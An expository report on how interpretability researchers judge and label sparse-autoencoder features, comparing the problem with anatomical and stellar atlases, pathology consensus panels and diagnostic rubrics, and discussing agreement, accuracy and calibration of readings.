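# Training and calibrating the judgment of interpretability researchers

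## What interpretability researchers judge, and what makes it hard to check

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Engineers choose the network's structure, data and training procedure, and training then sets the numbers, often billions, that produce the network's behaviour. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people "specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Researchers try to work out afterwards what the network has learned, by measuring and altering its internal activity.

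Interpretability researchers use software to take measurements, then judge what the measurements mean. Like a radiologist with an X-ray, they look at one case, compare it with others they have seen and record a verdict. In this report, a reader is a person who does this in either field, and a reading is each verdict they record. Medicine has trained and tested its readers for generations, but interpretability is much younger, and Barez and colleagues describe its scope and standards as still evolving.

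### From raw activity to a label

A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations. A single position in such a list, called a neuron, tends to respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore look instead for features, which are directions in the activations (particular weighted mixes of the numbers) that they treat as single units of meaning.

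The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small two-layer network. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for every candidate feature, f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU turns negative values into zero. The decoder uses those strengths to compute an approximation of the activation, x̂ = Vf + c, where each column of V is one feature's direction. Training minimizes the approximation error plus a penalty on the total strength, so that few features are active at a time. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The largest SAE had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token (a word or part of a word). The procedure doesn't name the features, so each is identified only by an index number.

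Feature 4017 is an invented case. A researcher interpreting it begins with its activating examples, the texts on which the feature is active, shaded to show where it is strongest. Eighteen of the twenty snippets are like "Her passport had expired in March", "The warranty ran out last year", "A lapsed gym membership" and "Rent was three weeks overdue". The other two are a line from a recipe and a football score. A natural first guess is "expired documents", but "lateness", "endings" and "things past a time limit" would also fit most of the snippets.

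To choose among the candidate labels, the reader writes new sentences and checks whether the feature activates. It is active on "the yoghurt was two days past its date", which counts against documents. It stays at zero on "the train was late" and "the concert ended at ten", which counts against lateness and endings. That leaves "things past a time limit", which the reader writes down as the feature's label, although the recipe and the football score remain unexplained.

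No one can do this by hand for a whole SAE, which typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features according to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of how labels fail. Researchers therefore automate the labelling. One language model reads the activating examples and writes a label, and a scoring model, often the same one, uses the label to predict which texts activate the feature. In *DECODE*'s scores, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Suppose the machine's label for feature 4017 is "expired documents" and it scores 0.8, a fairly good score, because most of the activating texts do concern documents. The label is still too narrow, but only someone who tested the feature on expired yoghurt would know that.

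All this evidence concerns what makes the feature active. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) recommends also describing a feature's effects on the rest of the network. One way to study these effects is steering, in which researchers force a feature's strength up or down and see how the output changes. If the label on feature 4017 is right, forcing the feature's strength up while the model describes a new library card should make the model describe the card as lapsed.

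Templeton and colleagues interpreted a real feature in the same way. It was active on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in a short Python program and on the same typo in two other programming languages, but not on "rihgt" in ordinary English, so it did not detect typos in general. It was also active on division by zero and invalid inputs, so it was not limited to typos in code. The team concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code. When they artificially raised its activation on a correct program, the model produced an error message for a bug that did not exist. When they forced its activation far down on a faulty program, the model gave the output that the program would have produced without the fault. The feature's activations and the effects of changing them both supported the interpretation, which is about as strong as evidence for an interpretation gets. Even so, the team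 did not claim that the feature covers all code errors, and suspected that many other features are also involved.

Features can combine into circuits. A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out one task, or that researchers claim do. Templeton and colleagues took a step toward finding circuits with a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They switched off features one at a time and measured how much each change lowered the likelihood of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". The features with the largest effects were related to Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. Together they look like a chain of reasoning from player to team to state to capital.

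### Six judgments, and one that is different

The phrase "we interpreted the feature" can cover several decisions:

- whether the examples share a pattern at all;
- what to call the pattern;
- whether a label that someone else proposed, or a machine did, fits the examples;
- whether two features are really one concept;
- which parts of the network belong to a circuit;
- when the evidence is enough to stop.

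A reader who makes one of these judgments well may not make the others well, and they call for different evidence. For example, studying a single feature, however carefully, cannot settle whether there is one concept or two. An expert in the study by Kim and colleagues compared two features of Gemma 2, an open language model from Google. One was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and the other was active only on "state". Each label was faithful to its own examples, but side by side the features looked like one pattern with "state" arbitrarily removed, and the expert marked the pair as a bad split. A single feature may also combine two concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, points out that if two concepts always occur together in the data, no method of this type can reliably separate them without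 further assumptions.

Identifying the features that matter in a circuit takes judgment because a feature's activity is a poor guide to its effect on the answer. In the Kobe Bryant example, the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and just three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal changed the answer most. Researchers also have to choose the comparison answer and decide where to cut off the list. Templeton and colleagues admit that the example is "somewhat cherry-picked" and that other comparison answers brought up less illuminating features.

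On when to stop, the three experts in the *DECODE* study, all with research experience in interpretability, differed mainly in how strict they were. Given somewhat untidy examples, one would accept the label where another would call the feature noise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that no neutral stopping point exists. A rough account may be enough for someone who wants to steer a model, while a guarantee about a safety-critical system requires far more precision. If Ayonrinde and Jaburi are right, two careful readers with different purposes can stop at different places without either being mistaken.

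Researchers also talk about "research taste", a sense for which problems are worth working on. This differs from judging what a particular feature represents. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on the middle layer of the model partly because they expected to find interesting, abstract features there, and it may take years to learn whether a choice like that was good. But if the question is whether a given feature tracks errors in code, a second reader can soon examine the same case without knowing the first reader's answer. This makes such readings easier to study and teach than taste.

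### Why there is no answer to look up

A radiologist who calls a shadow on a scan suspicious can often find out whether it was cancer. A pathologist examines tissue from the spot or, if nobody takes a sample, the patient's health over the following years gives a less certain answer. These checks have faults. The pathologist also relies on judgment, and patients whose scans looked clear seldom have a biopsy, so missed cancers are found late or never. But a tumour was either present or absent before anyone looked at the scan, and medicine already had a word for it.

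Interpretability resembles medical diagnosis in that the evidence is ambiguous, there are many cases, and the categories take practice to apply, but it has no equivalent of a biopsy to confirm the answer. Nobody designed feature 4017, so no specification gives its meaning. Kim and colleagues name this lack of a reference answer as the first obstacle to checking labels. Templeton and colleagues say it is also unclear what the "ground truth" objective for the SAE itself would be, and that the quantity they train on is only a stand-in for interpretability. The features may also represent the network poorly. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4, an OpenAI model, with an SAE's reconstruction of them. The model's predictions fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Researchers who study the features may therefore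 miss part of what the network computes, without knowing which part.

Newer tools present a different difficulty. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method in which one copy of a model puts an activation into words and another copy reconstructs the activation from those words alone. Because no one can check directly whether the explanation is true, the method uses good reconstruction as a proxy. The text sometimes contains details that weren't in the input, so Anthropic's researchers read it for recurring themes and look for independent support before they fully trust a finding.

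A second difficulty, which has no close parallel in the reading room, is that the right answer may have no name. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that machines' concepts differ from people's. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a unit whose activity OpenAI researchers found in 2017 to track whether a text was positive or negative. They consider the name reasonable, but say it makes it easy to forget that the machine's concept probably differs from the human one in systematic ways. A plainer example is a network trained on the board game Othello, in which researchers first looked for features meaning "black piece here" and "white piece here". As Templeton and colleagues recount, the network instead represented the squares as "current player's piece" and "other player's piece", a distinction people had words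 for but did not think of first.

Researchers don't yet know how much of a network lies beyond human vocabulary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call concepts that no translation could make intelligible "alien concepts", and they say the field depends on the hope, an unproved conjecture, that few such concepts matter. There is some reason for hope, since Hewitt and colleagues report that researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a critique of SAE research, finds that some researchers are inconsistent, acknowledging a gap between extracted features and human concepts but then relying on the two to match.

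Interpretability researchers have some advantages over radiologists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can observe a network exactly, repeat experiments on it perfectly, and intervene at any point in its computation. Radiologists can't experiment on patients this way. These advantages allow a weaker kind of check, in which researchers test the predictions that follow from a label. Researchers can also build a network with a property they planted on purpose and see whether readers find it. Neither check establishes what an ordinary feature in an ordinary model means, so the field has produced rival accounts of the same network behaviour, for instance of how small networks compose group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic.

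### Agreement, accuracy, calibration and usefulness

People who call a reader "good" may mean any of four properties. Agreement is how often readers give the same readings of the same cases. Accuracy is how often readings are correct. Calibration is how well a reader's stated confidence matches how often they are right, so about nine in ten of the readings they give with 90% confidence should be correct. Usefulness is whether a reading helps someone do something, such as predict or fix a failure.

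Suppose ten readers see only the twenty snippets for feature 4017, and all ten write "expired documents" with 95% confidence. They agree perfectly, but the yoghurt sentence shows that they are wrong. If they are usually wrong when they are this confident, they are also badly calibrated. The label could still be useful to an engineer who wants to flag conversations about lapsed passports. A reader who says "50%" to every yes-or-no question and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but not accurate enough to help anyone.

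Agreement is the easiest of the four to measure because it requires only a second reader, not an answer key. The three experts in Kim and colleagues' study reached moderate to substantial agreement, with kappa values (agreement corrected for chance) between 0.48 and 0.66. To estimate accuracy, the team had to make a key. One author labelled 233 features with help from a language model, and the experts' labels scored between 0.60 and 0.65 against that key, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match in every category. But the team states that the key reflects the author's interpretation and is not independent truth, so these scores are closer to measuring agreement with another reader who had more time. Calibration is hard to measure for the same reason, since nobody can count correct readings without a key.

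Usefulness is easier to check, because a tool either helps or does not. So far, though, there is little evidence of it. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) cites an argument by Orgad and colleagues that the field lacks criteria based on what people can do with a finding, and that few findings have led to concrete improvements in performance.

The kind of shared error in the passport example has happened with real data. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied an early language model from Google. They took the ten sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron, and two annotators independently noted whether the set had a pattern. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets, and they disagreed on only two. The team then repeated the exercise with randomly chosen directions, which there was no reason to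 think the model used, and both annotators found a pattern in 27 of 33 sets. When the sentences themselves were drawn at random, both saw a pattern in only 4 of 29 sets, so the top sentences really were alike.

The sentences were alike because the model places similar sentences close together, which is not evidence that the neuron represents what they share. The sentences furthest along almost any direction fall in some cluster, and which cluster depends on the collection of text. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 picked out questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages it picked out sentences that open with a date, and in novels, people pulling things from pockets and briefcases. On average the team counted 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections. The team studied one small model and interpreted single neurons rather than SAE features, but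 the problem does not depend on the model's size or on the use of single neurons. If the annotators had seen only the Quora questions, they could have agreed on "song titles", and a third annotator with the same ten sentences would probably have agreed with them.

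## Choosing the reference cases: what scientific atlases were for

The annotators who studied BERT could judge only the ten sentences they were shown, and ten sentences from another collection would often have led them to a different pattern. Anatomists, astronomers and radiologists had already faced the same difficulty. They could not show a student every skeleton or every star, so somebody had to choose the cases everyone else would learn from. From the sixteenth century onwards, they published carefully chosen specimens in large illustrated volumes called atlases.

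*The Image of Objectivity*, by the historians of science Daston and Galison (1992), argues that atlases supply a science with its "working objects". Natural objects vary too much to reason about directly. No two livers are alike, and a doctor who had seen only three would have a skewed idea of what livers are normally like. A working object is a manageable stand-in that everyone in the field shares, such as a picture of a typical liver or the museum specimen that represents a species. People form concepts from working objects and then apply those concepts to them, but the objects themselves are not yet concepts or theories.

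People also use atlases to train their eyes. Beginners learn which objects count as typical and how to look at them, and experienced readers go back to refresh their memory. When a new instrument arrives, everyone is a beginner. Daston and Galison's example is the X-ray atlases of the early twentieth century, when the whole profession had to learn to read images again. Interpretability researchers are in much the same position with sparse autoencoders.

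An atlas maker first has to decide which specimen to show and how much to tidy it. *Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 2007) sorts the answers under three ideals: truth-to-nature, mechanical objectivity and trained judgment.

### A perfect skeleton, a torn section and a standard star

Bernhard Albinus, professor of anatomy at Leiden, followed the ideal of truth-to-nature. For his 1747 atlas he cleaned and reassembled a skeleton, propped it up, and checked the position of the hips, chest and collarbones against a very thin man standing naked beside it. The artist, Jan Wandelaar, first drew the skeleton through a grid of squares from about 12.5 metres away. Ambrosio (2015) explains in *Objectivity and Representative Practices across Artistic and Scientific Visualisation* that Albinus wanted to avoid the distortions of perspective, which affect whatever lies away from the centre of the artist's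 view.

The printed plates show a corrected version of that skeleton. Albinus had picked it because it was male, of middle height and free of deformity, and where it still fell short he had the drawing changed, as a portrait painter removes a blemish from a handsome face. He saw no conflict between measuring exactly and improving the result. He wanted to show the human skeleton in general, which no single body matches, and he believed that knowing what it looked like took long experience of particular bodies.

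By the late nineteenth century many scientists distrusted this sort of improvement, because someone who corrects a specimen may alter it to fit a favourite theory. Under the ideal of mechanical objectivity, scientists were supposed to hold back and let a machine or a fixed procedure make the picture. Erwin Christeller applied this ideal strictly in his 1927 atlas of healthy and diseased organs. He advised other anatomists to send their actual tissue preparations to the publisher for mechanical reproduction. In his own plates he removed dust and crack lines but corrected nothing else, so they show the frayed edges of the tissue. Colour printing was crude at the time, and Christeller granted that drawings often had advantages, but he thought photographs far superior as proof.

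An atlas of unaltered individual specimens is hard to learn from, because every specimen differs from the next and an author who won't interpret them can't tell the student which differences matter. Daston and Galison write that many authors compromised by printing a range of individual cases and relying on readers to develop an eye for the pattern. According to the preface of a 1941 atlas of brain-wave recordings, readers needed a "seeing eye", which comes only from complete familiarity with the material.

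This is the ideal of trained judgment. In a short summary for *Objectivity in Science* (Padovani, Richardson and Tsou, 2015), Galison describes the expert it calls for as someone who has learned, by long and careful training and without needing special genius, to recognize patterns, discount artifacts of the apparatus and sort the world into categories.

Morgan, Keenan and Kellman's *Atlas of Stellar Spectra* (1943) was an atlas of this type for astronomers. A spectrum is a star's light spread out by wavelength, and its lines vary with the star's temperature and its luminosity, or true brightness. The atlas's 55 prints show most of the common kinds of spectrum. To classify a new star, an astronomer estimates its spectral type, which follows temperature, then judges its luminosity class, and finally refines the type by comparing the star with others of similar luminosity. "Nothing is measured",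 according to the introduction. The astronomer looks at the relative strength of certain lines, the width of others, and even a characteristic irregularity, and matches the whole to a standard spectrum, much as people recognize a face without measuring it. Morgan, Keenan and Kellman concede that observers are not always conscious of all the grounds for their judgment.

The three astronomers had a practical reason for refusing to print numerical rules. Some lines that strengthen with luminosity in one type of star weaken with it in another. How visible these changes are also depends on how finely the instrument spreads the light. In certain hot stars, the eye can tell giants from dwarfs by the width of the hydrogen lines on coarse spectra but not on finer ones. More detailed spectra were therefore sometimes less useful for classifying stars, and a numerical rule made for one instrument would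 fail on another.

Forty years later, in *The MK System and the MK Process*, Morgan reduced the method to asking whether an unknown spectrum is "like" or "not like" each standard in turn. Each standard is the spectrum of one actual star and defines a class. With experience, the astronomer's "like" judgments become stable. Some stars are like none of the standards. HR 4049, for example, has lines far too weak for any class. Morgan proposed separate systems with their own standard stars rather than stretching a class to fit it, and wrote their types in small letters and square brackets to distinguish them from the ordinary ones.

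Interpretability researchers could use this approach for concepts that have no name. A reader may be able to tell that a new feature behaves like a reference feature without having a good word for either. But matching specimens only guarantees consistent sorting. The astronomers also had independent measurements of colour and true brightness for many of the same stars, which they used to define the system more precisely. Interpretability researchers have no such measurements for features, although they can test whether two features that look alike also have similar effects when steered.

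### Objections to the three-stage story

The three ideals overlapped in time, rather than each replacing the last. William Hunter published portraits of individual pregnant wombs in 1774, a generation after Albinus, and said that he showed each object exactly as he saw it. In the 1870s, when mechanical objectivity was on the rise, Francis Galton exposed many criminals' portraits onto one photographic plate, hoping to produce their common type. A largely admiring review of the 2007 book in American Scientist (2008) points out that field guides still show an ideal member of each species of bird or plant, because that helps people identify one.

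Daston and Galison anticipated some of this. They call their chronology of the older atlases a tendency, with several approaches in use at once, and Galison wrote in 2015 that mechanical objectivity supplemented truth-to-nature without eliminating it. Their own evidence also shows that individual examples mix these approaches. Hunter injected spirits into a womb to restore the shape it had when he first opened the body. Despite his talk of mechanical reproduction, Christeller closely supervised his photographers and engravers and gave them detailed instructions.

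Ambrosio objects instead that the story gives scientists too much of the credit. Her research on the illustrator Wandelaar shows that he used his own judgment. In 1727 a publisher hired him to copy the plates for a Dutch translation of a book on the Cape of Good Hope. The German original showed a rhinoceros with one horn and heavy armour, in the style of Dürer's 1515 print, which artists had been copying for two centuries. The text, however, described an African animal with two horns. Wandelaar copied the old picture, then added a second one that followed the text, with two horns and smooth skin. The people who make the pictures also decide what readers will see, and in interpretability those people include the engineers who write the display software.

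The American Scientist review also makes the most useful objection for interpretability, that pictures are only one route to objectivity and historians have found statistics just as important. A researcher with a candidate label for a feature can look at examples, but can also count how often the label predicts the feature's activity. An atlas is good for teaching people what to look for, but it was never meant to establish how often they are right.

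So the three ideals are better treated as options, all still open to someone who builds an atlas today.

### What an atlas maker has to decide

Atlas makers have to decide whether to show an ideal or actual cases. An ideal picture leaves out the quirks of individual specimens, which suits a beginner who needs to know what to attend to, but nobody will ever find a specimen that matches it exactly. Eighteenth-century artists drew snowflakes as perfectly symmetrical, while photographs show that individual flakes never are. An ideal can also make real specimens look like mistakes. Walter Fitch, who illustrated many Victorian books on plants, warned other artists in 1869 that if they drew an odd orchid correctly, some authority might doubt their honesty, because the flower could contradict a favourite theory.

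Actual cases avoid this problem, but a single case may be defective in the very part the student needs to see. Hunter accepted that a figure combining several bodies could show at once what no single body did. The usual remedy is to print many actual cases, which raises the question of which ones to include.

Readers learn what is typical of a category from clear cases and where it ends from borderline ones. Rudolf Grashey, whose atlas of normal X-rays went through six printings between 1905 and 1939, gave special attention to borderline cases. A healthy skeleton can have unusual features that a doctor might mistake for disease. Grashey gave the most striking of these a "place of honour" and compared the pictures to wanted posters. He thought no single image, however typical, could show a reader where normal variation stops. Theodore Keats later devoted a book to such cases, the *Atlas of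 Normal Roentgen Variants That May Simulate Disease*.

Grashey also had to teach the faults of the instrument. X-rays miss some parts of the body, and some of the marks they show match nothing an anatomist can find by dissection. A small movement of the tube or the patient makes outlines appear and vanish. Radiologists photographed skeletons with metal tags on the parts so they could identify each shadow and learn how flattening a solid body distorts it.

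Reference cases can be sampled at random or selected. A random sample gives a fair idea of how common each kind of case is, but most of it may be easy and repetitive. A selected set covers the rare and difficult kinds but makes them look more common than they are, so a reader who trains only on selected cases may come to expect those kinds too often.

### Pathology Imagebase: an atlas by vote

In one modern medical project, a committee makes these decisions. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the shapes of its glands, from grade 1 (well-formed glands) to grade 5 (strands of cells and single cells scattered through the tissue). They often disagree on the grade, which doctors rely on to choose the treatment, so the International Society of Urological Pathology set up an online library of reference images. *Pathology Imagebase* (Egevad, Cheville and colleagues, 2017) describes three panels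 of 24 experts each, for the prostate, bladder and kidney. A panel member uploads microscope photographs, and the others vote from a menu without seeing one another's votes. Once two-thirds of the panel (16 people) choose the same answer, the software moves the image to the main database, which all of the society's members can use. By 2017 five projects had produced 287 such cases.

The prostate panel's first project, which Egevad, Delahunt and colleagues (2018) report in *Utility of Pathology Imagebase for standardisation of prostate cancer grading*, used 90 biopsies from a screening study in Stockholm. Nearly half the cancers in the original series were of the lowest grade, and the team expected many of those to be too easy to be informative, so they selected cases with a range of appearances instead. They also acknowledge that leading experts would probably not have found time for several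 hundred consecutive cases. Because easy cases are more common in everyday practice, the amount of disagreement in the project is a poor guide to how often pathologists disagree there.

The panel reached consensus on 50 of the 90 cases. It agreed on 16 of the 20 that the uploading pathologist had called grade 1, but on only 3 of the 14 that he had called grade 3. The members' database therefore has the fewest examples of the cases that pathologists find hardest. The team say that a higher threshold would have let them set a standard for only the most obvious cases. Any threshold is also partly arbitrary. One image missed inclusion by a single vote, with 15 of 24 (about 63%).

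The database still contains some difficult images. One was entered as grade 2 with exactly two-thirds of the votes, and Egevad and colleagues present it as an example of the fewest poorly formed glands that justify the grade. It serves the same purpose as one of Grashey's wanted posters. The database also improves on a printed plate with one name under it by showing members how all 24 experts voted, with the names removed, so they can tell a unanimous case from a narrow one.

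Voters also had to say whether each case was typical of its grade or bordered on a higher or lower one. Among the 23 experts who graded every case, one called 30 of the 90 typical, and another called 78 typical. An atlas maker who asks a single expert for "typical examples" may therefore get a selection that reflects the expert more than the category.

Cases without consensus stayed out of the members' database, but the team did not throw them away. They planned to compare the genetics of these cancers with those of the consensus cases. In a later paper, Egevad, Swanberg and colleagues (2020), in *Identification of areas of grading difficulties in prostate cancer*, returned to the 87 cases whose original slides were available for scanning. On 36 of them there was no consensus. Two of the authors went through all 36 and sorted them by the cause of the disagreement:

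| What the experts disagreed about | Cases |
|---|---|
| Whether glands were badly formed, or only looked so because the slice had caught them at an angle | 13 |
| Which of two patterns made up more of the tumour | 7 |
| Whether a small amount of a milder pattern should count | 8 |
| Whether a small amount of the most severe pattern was present | 6 |
| Other | 2 |

In the 15 cases in the second and third rows, the main difficulty was estimating how much of a pattern there was. More practice at recognizing patterns might not help much with those cases, but a clearer rule about proportions could. The rejected images, labeled with the causes of rejection, may be more useful to a teacher than another fifty easy ones.

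A vote among sixteen experts establishes a convention, but the experts can all make the same mistake. Egevad and colleagues accept this. They describe the grades as divisions of a biological continuum and expect research on tumour biology to refine grading beyond what expert consensus can achieve. Pathologists can eventually compare a grade with what happened to the patient. A panel voting on feature labels would have no equivalent outcome to check them against, so its consensus would deserve less trust than the pathologists' does.

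### What interpretability's own collections show

Interpretability researchers have already published several collections of this kind, mostly without a panel. In 2019, researchers at Google and OpenAI released the Activation Atlas, which covers InceptionV1, a network that recognizes objects in photographs. They recorded the network's activations on a large number of images, placed similar activations close together on a map, and divided the map into cells. They then averaged the activations in each cell and used software to generate an image to match the average. The activations were real and randomly sampled, but viewers see a synthetic image of their average. If two distinct groups fall in one cell, the image blends them, and viewers can't tell from the image that this has happened. Galton's composite portraits, the obvious precursor, have the same weakness.

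OpenAI Microscope, from 2020, was a reference library for the individual units of several vision networks. It represented each unit with a picture that software had adjusted, step by step, to make the unit as active as possible. It also included photographs that strongly activated the unit. The software goes further than Albinus, who started from a real skeleton and corrected its flaws, because it can start from random noise. The adjusted picture can reveal a lot about what activates a unit most strongly, but it doesn't show how the unit responds to ordinary photographs.

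The 2020 survey of early vision in InceptionV1 used the same sort of synthetic picture but added a good deal of trained judgment. It grouped the units in the network's first few layers by hand into families, such as units that respond to curves or to colour contrasts, and kept a separate group for units that fit no family. That was a sound decision, as was Morgan's decision to leave HR 4049 out of the standard boxes, because people using a classification with no place for misfits are tempted to force them into the existing groups.

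For language models, the main public collection is Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up SAE features from many open models. A feature's page typically leads with a machine-written label and the texts that activate the feature most, strongest first. It also has a chart of how often the feature reaches each level of activity, and visitors can test the label by typing in a sentence to see whether the feature responds. But visitors who read only the top of the page see only the extreme cases.

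This default does by a fixed rule what Albinus did by eye. It removes untidy and middling examples, leaving a set that looks far more uniform than the feature's activity as a whole. It still looks like mechanical objectivity, because the texts are real and unedited, and software chose them. Suppose feature 4017, the invented "things past a time limit" feature, is active on 10,000 texts in a collection. A page with the top 20 shows one text in 500, all from the same end of the range. If passports and memberships happen to produce the strongest activity, the yoghurt example will be among the other 9,980.

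The strongest-first page is worse than Albinus's plate in one respect. Albinus had studied many skeletons and knew what he was leaving out, whereas a visitor to a feature's page has usually seen nothing else of the feature. The visitor may also trust the page more because a machine assembled it. Around 1900, some surgeons similarly feared that judges and juries would take X-rays as infallible, and another, a Dr. Ames, complained that "the ray has many tricks".

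The strongest examples are still worth including, because beginners need clear cases and a feature's faintest activity may be noise. The mistake is showing nothing else. A better page for feature 4017 might have five of the strongest texts, fifteen drawn at random from evenly spaced levels of activity below them, and five near misses that do not activate the feature, such as "the train was late". It would also state how the texts were chosen and how much of each is shown. As the astronomers found with their spectra, the amount of detail affects what a reader can notice, and a ten-word snippet will not show a pattern that depends on the whole document.

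Interpretability also needs an equivalent of the normal variants that radiologists can mistake for disease. Bolukbasi and colleagues have in effect supplied some, in the random directions whose top sentences looked meaningful to their annotators. Teachers could mix the top sentences from random directions with those from real features, and reveal afterwards which were which. Such examples are easier to get than in radiology, where someone must find a healthy patient with a misleading bone, because researchers can generate a random direction in a moment and know exactly where it came from.

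An atlas of SAE features would not last as long as a medical atlas. Human bones are the same today as they were in 1747, and prostate glands in Stockholm look much like those in Sydney. A feature belongs to one SAE trained on one model, so researchers must start again with a new set when they move to the next model. A complete atlas would also require too many expert votes. The prostate panel cast 2,137 votes on its 90 cases, while 24 experts voting on every feature of even a small SAE, with 16,384 features, would cast 393,216.

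A collection organized by kind of case might remain useful after models change and the particular features in it become obsolete. It could include a feature with a clear and simple meaning, one that mixes two concepts, a pair that splits one concept arbitrarily (like the "sta" words with "state" removed), a label that is too narrow, and a random direction that looks meaningful. Each entry would need several examples from different models, including borderline ones, and a record of how experts had voted. A panel the size of the prostate group's could assemble a set of about a hundred.

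## Writing rating criteria and rules for labels

Two readers may set the boundary between categories differently, even when both have a hundred good reference features. Many fields try to prevent this with a rubric, a set of written criteria for scoring or classifying cases. Breast pathologists have tested how much such criteria help.

The cells lining a milk duct sometimes multiply harmlessly, which pathologists call hyperplasia. They can also form carcinoma in situ, a cancer still confined to the duct. Atypical hyperplasia lies in between, with some but not all of the signs of carcinoma in situ. The label affects treatment, because a patient with atypical hyperplasia may need only check-ups, while one with carcinoma in situ usually has surgery.

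In 1991 the pathologist Juan Rosai pointed out that, to his knowledge, nobody had tested whether pathologists could sort borderline breast lesions consistently. He sent internationally known specialists slides with the area to judge circled, and gave them five possible diagnoses to choose from (Sapino, Marchiò and Kulka, 2021, *"Borderline" Epithelial Lesions of the Breast*). The specialists applied their own criteria. In 1992 Schnitt and colleagues ran a similar exercise, but first gave the participants a written summary of the criteria used by David Page, a leading breast pathologist, and teaching slides of each type of lesion.

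| | Rosai (1991) | Schnitt and colleagues (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 5 | 6 |
| Cases | 17 | 24 |
| Possible diagnoses | 5 | 3 |
| Criteria | Each reader's own | Page's, with teaching slides |
| All readers agreed | 0 cases | 14 cases (58%) |
| All, or all but one, agreed | 3 cases (18%) | 17 cases (71%) |

In six of Rosai's cases, the diagnoses ranged from harmless hyperplasia to carcinoma in situ. One of his readers leaned towards benign diagnoses and another towards malignant ones, while none of Schnitt's readers leaned consistently either way.

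The criteria may not explain the whole difference, because this was not a controlled experiment. The readers and the lesions were different, and Rosai had chosen lesions because they were borderline. Schnitt's readers had fewer diagnoses to choose from, which makes agreement easier. They also received the criteria and the teaching slides together, so nobody can tell which helped.

A Brazilian study, *Treinamento e critérios padronizados aprimoram o diagnóstico de lesões pré-malignas da mama* (Salles, Gouvêa and colleagues, 2008), came closer to a fair test by using the same readers twice. Five community pathologists diagnosed 15 difficult cases by their usual criteria. Two years later they studied a tutorial with definitions and pictures, then diagnosed the same cases again, mixed with six new ones. Page's diagnoses served as the reference standard. On the original 15 cases, 45 of the 75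 readings matched Page's before the tutorial and 58 matched afterwards. The number of cases on which all five agreed with Page rose only from two to three.

Agreement among readers is a poor measure of whether criteria work, as one lesion shows. Before the tutorial, all five readers called it atypical hyperplasia, while Page, the expert, called it carcinoma in situ. Afterwards, three of the five agreed with Page, which lowered the agreement among the readers. The team had no comparison group that read the cases twice without a tutorial, so some of the improvement may have come from two more years of practice.

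Shared criteria still leave plenty of disagreement. In *Interobserver reproducibility of the Lagios nuclear grading system* (1999), six pathologists prepared with the same criteria and 12 training slides, but all six agreed on only 35% of 125 lesions. Discussing hard cases may help more. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, thirteen British and Irish specialists started with a kappa of 0.22 on ten lesions that the existing criteria had not settled. After two meetings about what each of them was looking at, their kappa rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. But they had discussed those same ten lesions, so they might not agree as closely on new ones.

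Raters sometimes disagree because of how a label is defined, and looking more carefully would not resolve the disagreement. Baker, Hasteh and Blair (2012), in *Atypical Ductal Hyperplasia at the Margin of Lumpectomy*, describe a survey in which 230 specialists looked at the same diagram of a partly filled duct beside an obvious carcinoma in situ. Of these specialists, 56.5% called the duct atypical hyperplasia and 43.5% called it carcinoma in situ. A diagram has no blurred cells or awkward angles, so they must have disagreed about how to apply the categories.

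Pathologists have tried to use a size limit to diagnose carcinoma in situ. Page's criteria require all its signs to be present in at least two duct spaces, while another rule sets the limit at 2 millimetres. The World Health Organization's 2019 classification accepts both. Sapino and colleagues think such limits are easier to apply consistently. But a precise limit can still be arbitrary. Rosai endorsed the remark that the dividing point is "far sharper in words than in the histologic images", and proposed replacing the separate names with grades of one condition.

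The in-between category, atypical hyperplasia, has some independent support. Page and his colleague William Dupont followed patients for years and found that the cancer risk of patients in this category was about midway between the risks of the groups on either side. The nearest equivalent for features is steering, so a rubric should include how steering a feature changes the model's output.

### Rubrics from 2023 and 2024

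Templeton and colleagues built on a study of a very small language model by the same Anthropic group, *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), which had a rubric of this type. The reader first forms an interpretation from the activating examples and from the words that the feature makes the model more likely to produce next. The reader then awards points for:

- confidence in the interpretation (0 to 3);
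- how well the words that activate the feature fit it (0 to 5);
- how well the promoted next words fit it (0 to 3);
- how specific it is (0 to 3).

If some promoted words don't fit, the reader can add one point when a clear gap in strength separates them from the words that fit. A feature with a perfect score for its promoted words can't get this point, so the maximum is 14.

Adam Jermyn, a member of the team, scored 412 slices of activity from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. Each slice came from one of 11 evenly spaced levels of activity, because the team thought earlier work had relied too much on examples with the strongest activity. The median slice of a feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning that Jermyn couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Since the only rater was also an author, the exercise could not show whether other people would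 use the scale in the same way.

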